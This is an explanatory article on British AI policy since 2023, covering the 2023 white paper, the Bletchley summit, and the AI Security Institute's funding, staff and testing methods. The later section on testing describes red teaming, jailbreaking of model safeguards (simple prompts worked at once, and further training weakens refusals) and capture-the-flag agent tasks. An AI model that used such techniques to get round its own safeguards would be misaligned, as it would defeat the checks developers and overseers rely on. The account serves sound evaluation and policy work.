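# British AI safety policy since 2023: the AI Security Institute and the drive for AI growth

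## British AI policy before the 2023 summit

Since 2023 British governments have tried both to lead the world in making artificial intelligence (AI) safe and to spread its use quickly through the economy and public services. The first aim led to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks (it was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). The second led to a programme of data centres, agreements with AI companies and AI tools for the state's own work. Both aims, and the habit of pursuing them without a new law, are older than the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

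### Models, tests and harms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote out. Many models do one job, such as spotting tumours on a scan. A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text, and the same model can draft a letter, write software or answer a medical question. In 2023 British officials mostly called such general-purpose models "foundation models", because other firms build products on top of them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Models can lose this status quickly. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model then but had fallen well behind two years later.

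Evaluating a model means measuring what it can do and how it behaves, usually by setting it tasks under controlled conditions and scoring the results. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyber attack might give it a practice network to break into and count the steps it completes. Evaluators also test safeguards by trying to get round the measures a developer has added to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. Breaking into the network shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with a better prompt or better tools.

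The harms at issue differ mainly in their cause. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to do damage, for instance by having it write malicious software. In an accident, the system fails or acts in a way nobody expected. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In 2023 this was a contested forecast about future systems. Everyday harms, such as a hiring tool that marks down women or a benefits system that wrongly flags a claimant, were already happening.

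*Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, groups the harms of AI a little differently. It puts discrimination in hiring under accidents, and adds structural harms, such as job losses, and "upstream" harms, such as poor labour practices or the improper use of personal data to build a system. Some commentators at the time warned of risks to human existence, while others condemned the warnings as baseless. The institute argued that this dispute mattered less than it seemed, because both camps needed regulators who could look inside the companies that build the models. This is right about legal powers but less obviously right about staff and money, since people who can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon can seldom audit a hiring tool.

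### How Britain makes such policy

A government department, under a minister, often sets out its policy in a white paper, which states what the government intends and may ask for comments. A white paper has no legal force, and the next minister can drop it. In February 2023 the government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and put it in charge of AI.

Enforcement mostly falls to regulators, which are public bodies that Parliament has given powers over one industry or one kind of law. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law across the economy, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises banks and insurers, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical products. These bodies already had powers over firms that used AI, so ministers could fairly claim in the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021)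 that the technology was not unregulated.

Parliament monitors AI policy through select committees, small cross-party groups of members that question ministers and outside witnesses and publish reports. A committee can embarrass a government but cannot order it to act. At the start of each parliamentary session, the monarch reads out the King's Speech, which ministers write and which lists the bills they plan to introduce. People who want an AI law therefore check each speech for one.

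Suppose the government wants to test a frontier model before its public release. A minister can announce a policy of testing such models, but this does not oblige companies to give officials access. A company can make a voluntary commitment to give access, but it can withdraw that commitment without breaking the law. Parliament can pass a statute, also called an Act, that requires access and penalises refusal. Similarly, a public body on a statutory footing has powers and duties set by an Act of Parliament, and a minister alone cannot create or remove them.

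Devolution complicates any attempt to pass a single AI law for the whole United Kingdom. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control areas such as health and education, while Westminster controls data protection. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* that a law covering every use of AI would have to rest on powers Westminster has kept, win the consent of the devolved governments, or override them against convention. This gave ministers a practical reason, besides any dislike of regulation, to leave AI to the regulators of each sector.

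### The starting position

The government had settled on that course in 2018, when it agreed with a House of Lords select committee that "blanket" regulation of AI would be inappropriate at that stage and that existing regulators were best placed to judge what their sectors needed. In its 2021 national strategy, the government defended the choice but also listed the problems with it.

The main argument for the sector approach was that AI harms are often old harms in a new form. This makes it hard to say where the "AI part" of a problem begins, and a general law would still leave the hard questions to be settled for each use. Regulators could also act sooner than Parliament could agree on a regime for everything. Ministers conceded, however, that regulators might give firms contradictory instructions, that their remits overlapped, and that some issues could fall between them. They left three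 options open: removing existing burdens, keeping the sector approach, or adding principles or rules that would apply across all sectors. The government planned to choose among them in a white paper in early 2022.

The strategy ranked Britain third in the world for private investment in AI companies in 2020, behind the United States and China. Britain's best-known AI laboratory was DeepMind in London, and ministers often cited its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, and the other frontier companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had their headquarters in California. Any British rule for frontier models would therefore apply mainly to foreign-owned companies.

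After Brexit, Britain did not have to follow the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, which would ban some uses of AI outright, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones and leave the rest fairly free. Ministers described their freedom to set a "pro-innovation" course as an opportunity. There was a serious case for waiting. Roberts and colleagues noted that European legislators had to revise their draft when large language models arrived, because they had built it around particular uses of AI.

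The 2021 strategy emphasised growth, but in it the government also said that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's that pursues ends its makers did not intend. The government told the Office for AI, one of its units, to coordinate work on assessing such risks. This was more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so British interest in extreme risk predated the public excitement of 2023.

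### The white paper of March 2023

The promised white paper came out on 29 March 2023, about a year late. In the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state at DSIT, kept the sector approach and added five principles for every regulator to apply:

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and resist attack, and those responsible should keep checking for risks.
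- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when and why an organisation uses AI and, as far as the risk demands, how the system reaches its decisions.
- Fairness: a system should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or distort markets.
- Accountability and governance: somebody identifiable should answer for the system at each stage of its life.
- Contestability and redress: people whom an AI decision harms should have a way to challenge it, although the government created no new right to do so.

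The white paper gives the example of a fictional recruitment firm that uses AI to shortlist candidates. The existing equality regulator, data protection regulator and inspectorate for employment agencies would write joint guidance telling the firm what to disclose, how to check its suppliers, how to look for bias and how to let rejected candidates object. The firm could then use published technical standards to show that it had complied. A team inside government would keep a register of AI risks, watch for new ones and check whether the scheme worked. The government ruled out a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and conflict with the existing regulators.

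The UK Government based its approach on regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under this approach, a chatbot that handles complaints for a clothes shop would need less scrutiny than one that helps to diagnose patients, even if both run on the same model. The government also wanted regulators to consider the risks of not using AI, such as a hospital going without a useful tool.

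Ministers declined to legislate, arguing that new duties could burden firms, especially small ones, and that a statute might be out of date before it took effect. They also wanted more evidence first, and cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, which warned that rushed rules could stifle innovation. They expected to require regulators later to have "due regard" to the five principles, once parliamentary time allowed, but would drop this plan if the voluntary version worked.

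The argument about burdens applies poorly to that duty, which would have fallen on regulators. Some regulators had told the government that they lacked a legal basis for applying the principles, and businesses had complained that the lack of common rules left them uncertain. The case for waiting was strongest against a detailed code for companies, but few people in the British debate were asking for one.

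### The gap over general-purpose models

Rules based on how AI is used are hard to apply to a product with no particular use, as the UK Government acknowledged in a case study on large language models. It accepted that these models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly spread to every product that other firms had built on it. It nevertheless judged specific action "premature". It declined to shift legal responsibility towards developers because it feared this would hamper them, but promised to make the models a focus of its monitoring. It also raised the firmer options of tracking the computing power used to train models and legally requiring developers to report models above a certain size. The consultation asked whether measuring computing power would be a useful tool.

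Critics soon pointed out this gap. In May 2023 Roberts and colleagues praised much of the sector approach, especially its room for experiment, but argued that it was unlikely to cope with general-purpose AI. They expected regulators to interpret the principles differently, firms to look for the most lenient interpretation, and even a well-funded central team to struggle to coordinate so many bodies. They also doubted that the funding would come. A data protection bill then before Parliament would have given ministers a say over the Information Commissioner's codes of practice, and the government's own advisory centre on data ethics had stopped mentioning the statutory independence once planned for it. Roberts and colleagues warned that Britain could end up a "reluctant follower" of other countries' rules if it continued on this course.

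The Ada Lovelace Institute asked the law firm AWO to assess how the scheme would handle three imagined harms, assuming that the white paper and the data protection bill were both implemented. For a mortgage lender that analysed applicants' biometric data, AWO found a regulator with strong powers and a free ombudsman for complaints. For software that managed workers' shifts, it thought a regulator was unlikely to prevent the harm. It found the weakest protection for people who took advice on their benefits from a government chatbot built on a foundation model. There it rated prevention "very unlikely" because prevention depended entirely on the data protection regulator. These are lawyers' judgements on hypothetical cases, for a client with a position in the debate, but it is plausible that protection depended on whether the sector already had a strong regulator. The institute called for legislation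 on foundation models as soon as possible, with compulsory reporting by their developers.

One witness defended the white paper in evidence to a committee of the UK Parliament, arguing that its premises still held after the arrival of large language models because existing law still applied and because using a model to write poetry carries different risks from using it to recommend treatment. This is a good argument about harms that arise from a firm's use of a model, but a much weaker one about misuse. A criminal who asks a model for help with a cyber attack belongs to no regulated sector, and only the developer can test the model and fix its safeguards before release. The scheme gave developers no regulator of their own. Later plans to legislate addressed this gap, but the first response was a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023.

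### Two aims, one argument

The government considered safety and growth compatible. Donelan reasoned that people will not use technology they distrust, so dealing with the risks would speed adoption. The white paper therefore set three objectives: growth through easier innovation, public trust, and a stronger British position as a global leader in AI. This reasoning works best for harms that customers notice. It gives a government much less reason to spend money on rare and extreme dangers, which got little space in the white paper. Existential risk appears in a box about the central risk team, as an example of an improbable but very damaging risk.

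The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, published a national survey in June 2023 in which 62 per cent of respondents said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. This was the most popular of the measures reported, but ministers had put off introducing such laws and regulations.

Before the 2023 summit, the UK Government had already said it wanted both to lead on AI governance and to expand the use of AI. In September 2021 its *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, the press release for the national strategy, promised to make the country a global leader in governing AI and to increase businesses' use of AI. In March 2023 the government wrote that Britain had to act quickly to keep leading the international conversation on AI governance, and Donelan's foreword to the same document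 promised "the best place in the world to build, test and use AI technology".

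## The Bletchley Park summit and the founding of the institute, 2023

Seven months after the white paper, the government invited 27 other countries to Bletchley Park to discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, still favoured light regulation. His ministers kept the sector approach and added three things that needed no new law: a taskforce, a summit and a permanent body to test the most capable models.

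### Why ministers turned to extreme risks

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, dates British worry about catastrophic AI to about 2012, when companies such as DeepMind began to make impressive progress. But it remained a specialist concern until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other well-known figures called in an open letter for a pause in AI development. At the end of May hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared "the risk of extinction from AI" to pandemics and nuclear war. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" by the time Sunak announced his summit in June.

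Sunak had meanwhile met the heads of three leading laboratories at Downing Street on 24 May: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME, for *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), that Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed the statement about pandemics and nuclear war. That statement was not published until the following week, so the three men may have signed it before publication, or the sources may have confused two conversations.

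TIME also reported that each of the three agreed at the meeting to let British officials test new models before release. Sunak announced this in June as a promise of "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". His officials had negotiated that wording with the companies but still had to work out what it meant and settle the technical details.

Sunak also hoped for a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023). A few days later, he offered Britain as the intellectual and "geographical home" of AI regulation, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023). His government had declined to write any AI regulation less than three months earlier. The summit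 created neither the regulator nor the research centre.

The UK government promoted AI growth alongside safety from the start. Its press release of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the experts' warning about dangers to humanity. It also announced that the American data company Palantir would put its European headquarters for AI development in Britain, and argued that leaving the European Union let the country act faster.

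Several advisers helped to shape the government's response to worries about AI. The best known was Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the state's funder of high-risk research. He was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies and helped to design the taskforce in the spring of 2023. He told TIME that governments had protocols for communicating with one another but, until that year, had none for communicating with OpenAI and Anthropic. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join DSIT in April, pressed the case inside the department. Some journalists attributed the change in policy to effective altruism, a movement with roots in Oxford and wealthy backers in Silicon Valley, many of whose members regard AI as a threat to human survival. The movement did have influence, but that alone does not explain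 the timing, because its members had been making the same case for years. By June 2023 the companies' own leaders were making it too, and the prime minister had a reason to listen because he was looking for a role for Britain after Brexit.

### From taskforce to institute

The Foundation Model Taskforce began mainly as a growth project. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, dated 24 April 2023, ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. They wanted "sovereign" capability and cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity. They also promised work on safety, justifying this largely by Donelan's argument that trust would speed adoption. They modelled the taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce,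 which had worked with unusual speed and freedom to make decisions.

By 18 June, when the government announced that Ian Hogarth would chair the taskforce, the emphasis had changed, and his first job was safety research in time for the summit. Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In April he had argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing what he called the race to "God-like AI". On 7 September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". The report did not cover the public-service pilots.

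Hogarth found one frontier AI researcher, Rajkumar, in a department of about 1,500 civil servants. Eleven weeks later he said the team had "over 50 years" of combined experience at the frontier. By 30 October, Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150 years and the number of partner organisations at 11. Adding up years of experience makes a small team sound larger than it is. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* put the technical staff at just over 30 after nearly a year, which was still fast hiring for a government department competing with the salaries of AI companies.

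The turn towards security in the institute's 2025 name had a precedent in the taskforce's advisory board in the summer of 2023. Three of the board's first seven members worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who had run a team at OpenAI, supplied technical expertise. The taskforce chose only one member to speak for everyday uses of AI, a family doctor who chaired the academy of medical colleges.

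Hogarth called the taskforce a "start-up inside government", but DSIT's most senior civil servant was responsible for its spending, the department's ministers answered for it in Parliament, and Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. On 2 November, at the summit, the government launched the AI Safety Institute as the taskforce's successor, with Hogarth staying on as chair. Ministers created it by announcement rather than by statute, so it had no power to demand access to a model. Its £100 million in funding was around ten times the budget of its American counterpart, according to TIME.

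### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth came to the post owning shares in companies he would have to examine. At his appointment, the government said only that he would sell personal holdings in firms that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register last updated in February 2025, lists the firms that fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in all but Stability AI, from which he arranged to make no personal gain. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although officials had judged it out of scope.

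The sales used June 2023 prices, whatever the date of the deal, so that Hogarth could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment. This mattered most for Anthropic, whose value rose steeply in the following years. He also agreed not to share confidential information with outside interests and to take no part in purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a stake.

These terms dealt well with the chance that Hogarth might enrich himself directly, but they were weaker on his continuing job as a partner at Plural, a venture capital fund. He had to withdraw from decisions there about companies within the institute's scope, and the department decided which companies those were. The register gives neither the size of his holdings nor the dates he sold them, so outsiders cannot easily check how quickly he disposed of them. He chaired the institute until December 2025.

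### Who came, and why China did

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments from every inhabited continent sent representatives, and Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, attended, as did Altman and Musk. The taskforce opened the event by demonstrating what AI models could do. The AI Safety Institute later said this was part of an effort to ground the discussion in evidence. For the same purpose, the UK government had prepared a discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). Its reviewers included Bengio and Christiano, but also Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

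The invitation to China was controversial. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, urged him to withdraw it. Sunak replied in a speech a week before the summit that no serious strategy for AI could leave out one of the world's leading AI powers. According to the summary of Lawfare's *Matt Clifford on China, AI Safety, and Entrepreneurship*, Clifford, who prepared the summit as Sunak's representative, later described "surprising commonalities" between Chinese and Western views of AI safety. China signed the summit's declaration, the least demanding part of the summit, but was not among the governments that agreed the statement on testing the next day. This division made some sense, since a government can discuss the risk of an accident with a rival more easily than it can share test results about cyber weapons.

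### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), agreeing that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. Two weeks earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) had reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak was pressing other countries to accept this language. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, AI making disinformation worse, and systems whose aims diverge from what people intend. They said these dangers arise partly because nobody fully understands the models' capabilities or can easily predict them.

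The countries said that the companies developing frontier models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Their own agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies, which could differ from country to country. They also acknowledged the value of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, wording that resembles the British white paper's.

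The Declaration contains no binding duty, no deadline except a hope of meeting again in 2024, and no level of danger at which a developer should stop. It does not mention military uses or job losses, or use the words "extinction" or "existential". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times. Signing it committed governments to little, which is partly why both the United States and China signed. It was useful because it gave later negotiators a description of the problem that neither government could easily disown. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

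### What the companies agreed about testing

On the second day, a smaller group discussed who should check the models. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten governments, the European Union and ten companies agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models against risks to national security, safety and society. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They accepted that models should be tested both before and after release, and that developers and governments shared responsibility for safety. The governments planned to invest in their own ability to test, work towards common standards and share results with countries where a model would be used.

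The UK government described this as a move away from leaving safety judgements solely to the companies. That was true of testing, but companies still decided whether to release a model. None promised to delay or withdraw a model that did badly, and none accepted a legal duty to hand one over. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, wrote that details of the promised early access were "light".

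The wording created a further difficulty for Britain. The governments each recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test the frontier models "developed within their countries". Most frontier companies were American, so the American government had the main responsibility. Countries where people only used the models kept a general right to protect their citizens. Britain's planned role therefore depended on the goodwill of the companies and, less obviously, of the American government.

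Harris announced an American AI safety institute on 1 November. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counted it and its British counterpart among the summit's major tangible outcomes. As its first milestone, the British institute aimed to have its evaluations ready for models due for release in 2024.

### An international scientific report

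The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an independent international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, as recorded in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Bengio agreed to lead this "State of the Science" report. It was meant to summarise existing research so that governments could start from the same evidence, much as climate negotiators use the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It was not meant to recommend policies.

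Bengio's group published an interim version in May 2024. The first full edition came out in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*, and the second in February 2026. Critics could reasonably object to the choice of Bengio, who had signed both open letters of 2023 and sat on the taskforce's advisory board. But a report with authors and reviewers from many countries gave his opponents more chance to correct him than a speech or a declaration would have.

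### The objections

Before the summit, critics attacked its subject, its guest list and its closeness to the AI companies. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, described complaints about a "narrow cast list" and a "doom-laden focus", but thought Sunak deserved credit for attempting to lead. The Citizens, a campaign group, argued in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) that biased algorithms, monopolies and election disinformation were already causing harm and were barely on the summit's agenda.

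The organisers could point to the Declaration, in which governments affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing fairness, bias, privacy and human rights. According to the UK government's summaries, one of the first day's roundtables covered frontier AI's effects on society, while others covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. Officials could also argue that other international bodies already worked on everyday harms and that a two-day meeting needed a narrow subject. This argument was less persuasive because Britain had declined to legislate on those harms at home too, and lawyers working for the Ada Lovelace Institute had found weak protection for some people at risk.

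More than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, told Sunak in a letter days before the summit that he had shut out the communities and workers AI would affect most. Ministers told the UK Parliament afterwards that they had gathered views from "hundreds of UK stakeholders" beforehand, and some civil society groups and academics attended the first day. But being consulted in advance is different from taking part in negotiations, and the published statement on testing lists governments and companies as participants, with no union or consumer group among them.

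The Citizens blamed the summit's priorities on ministers being "so cosy with Big Tech". The suspicion had some basis, since the companies had helped to raise the alarm, supplied the models to test and sat in the session that decided how testing would work. A focus on future catastrophe could also draw attention away from their present behaviour. But independent scientists gave the same warnings, and outside testing could embarrass a company with a product to sell. The taskforce argued that only the state could be a neutral examiner, but it was not wholly neutral itself because it needed the companies' permission to test their models.

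After leaving office, Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* recorded his assurance that he would not advise the company on specific British policy matters. Clifford also took a job at Anthropic, and in September 2026 he gave up the chair of ARIA, which was a customer of the company. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* quoted the head of a parliamentary committee calling the overlap a clear conflict of interest. Neither job is evidence that Anthropic steered decisions in 2023, but both make it harder to dismiss the campaigners' concern about how small this circle was.

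After the summit, the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* judged that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's claim to lead, and doubted they would do so again. It also noted that the evening news had focused on driverless cars and possible cancer cures. Sunak had wanted this emphasis. Like Donelan in the white paper, he tied safety to adoption, and he had called a loss of public trust the overarching risk.

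### Seoul and the institutes abroad

Chambers reported that the plan at Bletchley was for South Korea to co-host a smaller, virtual summit within six months and for France to host the next in-person one. Britain and South Korea held their summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, which made the group wider than the one that had discussed testing at Bletchley.

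Each company promised to publish, before the French summit, a framework for handling severe risks. The framework would define when a risk became intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below that threshold. If the company could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. This was a clear advance on Bletchley, where nobody had agreed any condition for stopping. But each company set its own threshold and decided for itself whether a model had crossed it. A company that missed the deadline or later loosened its framework faced criticism but no penalty.

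Most of the large American signatories published frameworks. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to do so, which turned part of the Seoul promise into a legal duty there. Britain had helped to obtain the promise but had no equivalent law.

Ten countries and the European Union also agreed at Seoul to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their institutes formed an international network, which did not include China and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes were meant to compare methods and run joint tests, so that developers would not face a different test in every country and smaller states would not have to start from nothing.

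Britain removed the word "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States did the same a few months later. In December 2025 the network also dropped the word, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name described the technical work fairly but no longer indicated the purpose of the measurements.

The institutes survived the change of fashion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, many of which had British help. Several use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations. Access to unreleased models is harder to share than a method, and in November 2026 the British institute still relied on companies' goodwill for it. That autumn it lost early access to new American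 models for 17 days, after the White House reportedly asked developers to let American agencies finish their reviews first.

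## How the institute tests AI models and on what terms it gets them

The institute has no legal right to see a model, so it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. Its researchers set tasks for a model, attack its safeguards and report what they find to the developer and to ministers. The institute also has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers who look for ways to reduce the risks, according to its *About* page.

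### Money, staff and leaders

The taskforce started with £100 million, and by mid-2026 the institute put its funding at £66 million a financial year, plus priority access to state computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* allotted it £240 million from the research budget for the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. The two annual figures may not cover the same spending, but they suggest a roughly flat budget until 2030. The American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press (2026) put at about one-eighth of the British budget.

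Staff numbers grew faster than funding. The institute had two dozen researchers in February 2024 (AI Safety Institute, 2024) and more than 100 technical staff by the end of March 2026 (DSIT, 2026). It had published results for four models by October 2024. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute pays less than private employers, but they think it has been good at bringing technical talent into government. It can offer researchers access to unreleased models and some influence over what governments do about them. In May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests and with which it competes for staff. Its agreement with the American institute the month before had provided for exchanges of experts.

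Several of the institute's leaders came from AI laboratories. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer since 2024 and the prime minister's adviser on AI, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, who became director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ.

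People who have worked at an AI laboratory know what to ask for and can tell when a badly built test is making a model underperform. But a researcher who may later want a better-paid job at a laboratory has some reason not to antagonise it. The institute has been frank about broken safeguards in its published reports, which is mildly reassuring, but outsiders cannot judge the findings it keeps confidential.

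### The main kinds of test

The quickest way to test a model is to ask it a set of questions. Before the Bletchley summit, researchers gave a series of language models 101 questions on microbiology and found that accuracy had risen from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. For open questions, experts write a marking scheme, a second model applies it, and staff check that model's marks against those of human experts. Question sets let the institute test many topics in a few days, but answering questions is not much like carrying out an attack. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute published in October 2024, warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

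Agent tasks come closer to real use. The evaluators connect the model to software called a scaffold, which lets it act on a computer. The model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it on an isolated machine and returns the output, and this repeats until the model finishes the task or runs out of time. Many of the institute's agent tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, a format borrowed from hacking competitions, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Scoring is simple because the evaluators only have to check whether the model produced the string.

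Most flag challenges test one or two skills, but a real attack takes many steps in a row. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a long sequence of steps, such as breaking into one machine and using what it finds there to reach the next. A long sequence is much harder than its individual steps. A model with a nine-in-ten chance of getting each step right and no chance to retry would complete a 20-step attack only about one time in eight. In early 2026 the institute compared seven models on two ranges it had commissioned or built for the purpose.

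For some questions, the institute uses expert red teaming instead of automatic scoring. Specialists spend time probing what a model will do. They may work through the steps of a particular crime, or give the model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. This gives a much fuller picture, but it usually covers only a few scenarios, each tried once.

A human uplift study measures whether a model makes people better at a harmful task than existing tools do, such as an internet search. Of these tests, it comes closest to measuring what policymakers want to know, but it is among the slowest. The tasks must be harmless but similar enough to the dangerous ones to be informative. The institute's early work shows why the comparison group matters. In 2023 it worked with Trail of Bits, a security firm, to judge whether language models would help a novice carry out a cyber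 attack. The experts thought the models might help with a limited number of tasks, but nobody measured how novices did without a model. Other early work found that models and web search often gave much the same information. Models could also coach a user through problems, but they were wrong so often that they might leave a novice worse off.

A jailbreak is a successful attack on a model's safeguards, such as a carefully worded prompt. If a company lets customers train a model further, that training can also weaken its refusals. When the institute and Faculty tried to jailbreak models in 2023, simple prompts worked immediately on one model, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

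The institute planned to combine these methods in three tiers, according to how worrying the early results were:

| Tier | What staff do | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored prompts and tools, new attacks on safeguards, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes with an uplift study | Several weeks |

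A model that triggered every tier could therefore need more than a month of testing. The scheme saves effort only if the quick tests reliably pick out the models that need slower tests. The institute called it an open scientific question whether they do, since an easy test can miss a danger that a harder one would find.

### Inspect

The institute writes its tests in Inspect, free evaluation software that it released in the spring of 2024. *Inspect*, the institute's documentation for the software, divides an evaluation into a dataset of tasks and correct answers, a "solver" that gives each task to the model, and a "scorer" that marks the result.

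One of its examples tests whether a model can follow what another person believes. A sweater is in a bucket when Noah leaves the patio, and Hannah then moves it to the pantry. The dataset contains this story, a question about where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the expected answer, the pantry. The solver asks the model to reason step by step, collects its answer and has it criticise its own work. A second model then marks the answer. Evaluators can run the same test on another company's model by changing one line, and the program logs everything the model did. It also lets people attempt the computing tasks given to agents, so that evaluators can compare their performance.

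Sharing the software made results easier to compare, because two institutes that test a model with different scaffolds may get different scores for reasons unrelated to the model. The American institute rebuilt one of its public cyber tests around Inspect before the joint exercises of 2024. In November that year, Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a public library of dozens of ready-made tests, assembled with two outside organisations. By June 2026 the library had more than 200 tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. By then, Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had replaced its own system with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had built its testing platform on Inspect.

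The institute publishes its testing software and many general tests but keeps its most sensitive tasks private. If those tasks leaked, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and high scores would no longer mean much.

### One test from start to finish: Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024

The British and American institutes published their first joint test of an unreleased model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. Far stronger models have since replaced it, so the scores are out of date, but the institutes described their method in unusual detail.

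Anthropic gave both institutes access for a limited period before it released the model on 22 October. Each ran its own tests, and they compared methods and helped each other interpret the results. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered biology, cyber attack, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. These topics largely matched the existing priorities of the British institute, which had decided to concentrate on risks with the greatest potential for harm and on subjects, such as national security, where government had its own expertise.

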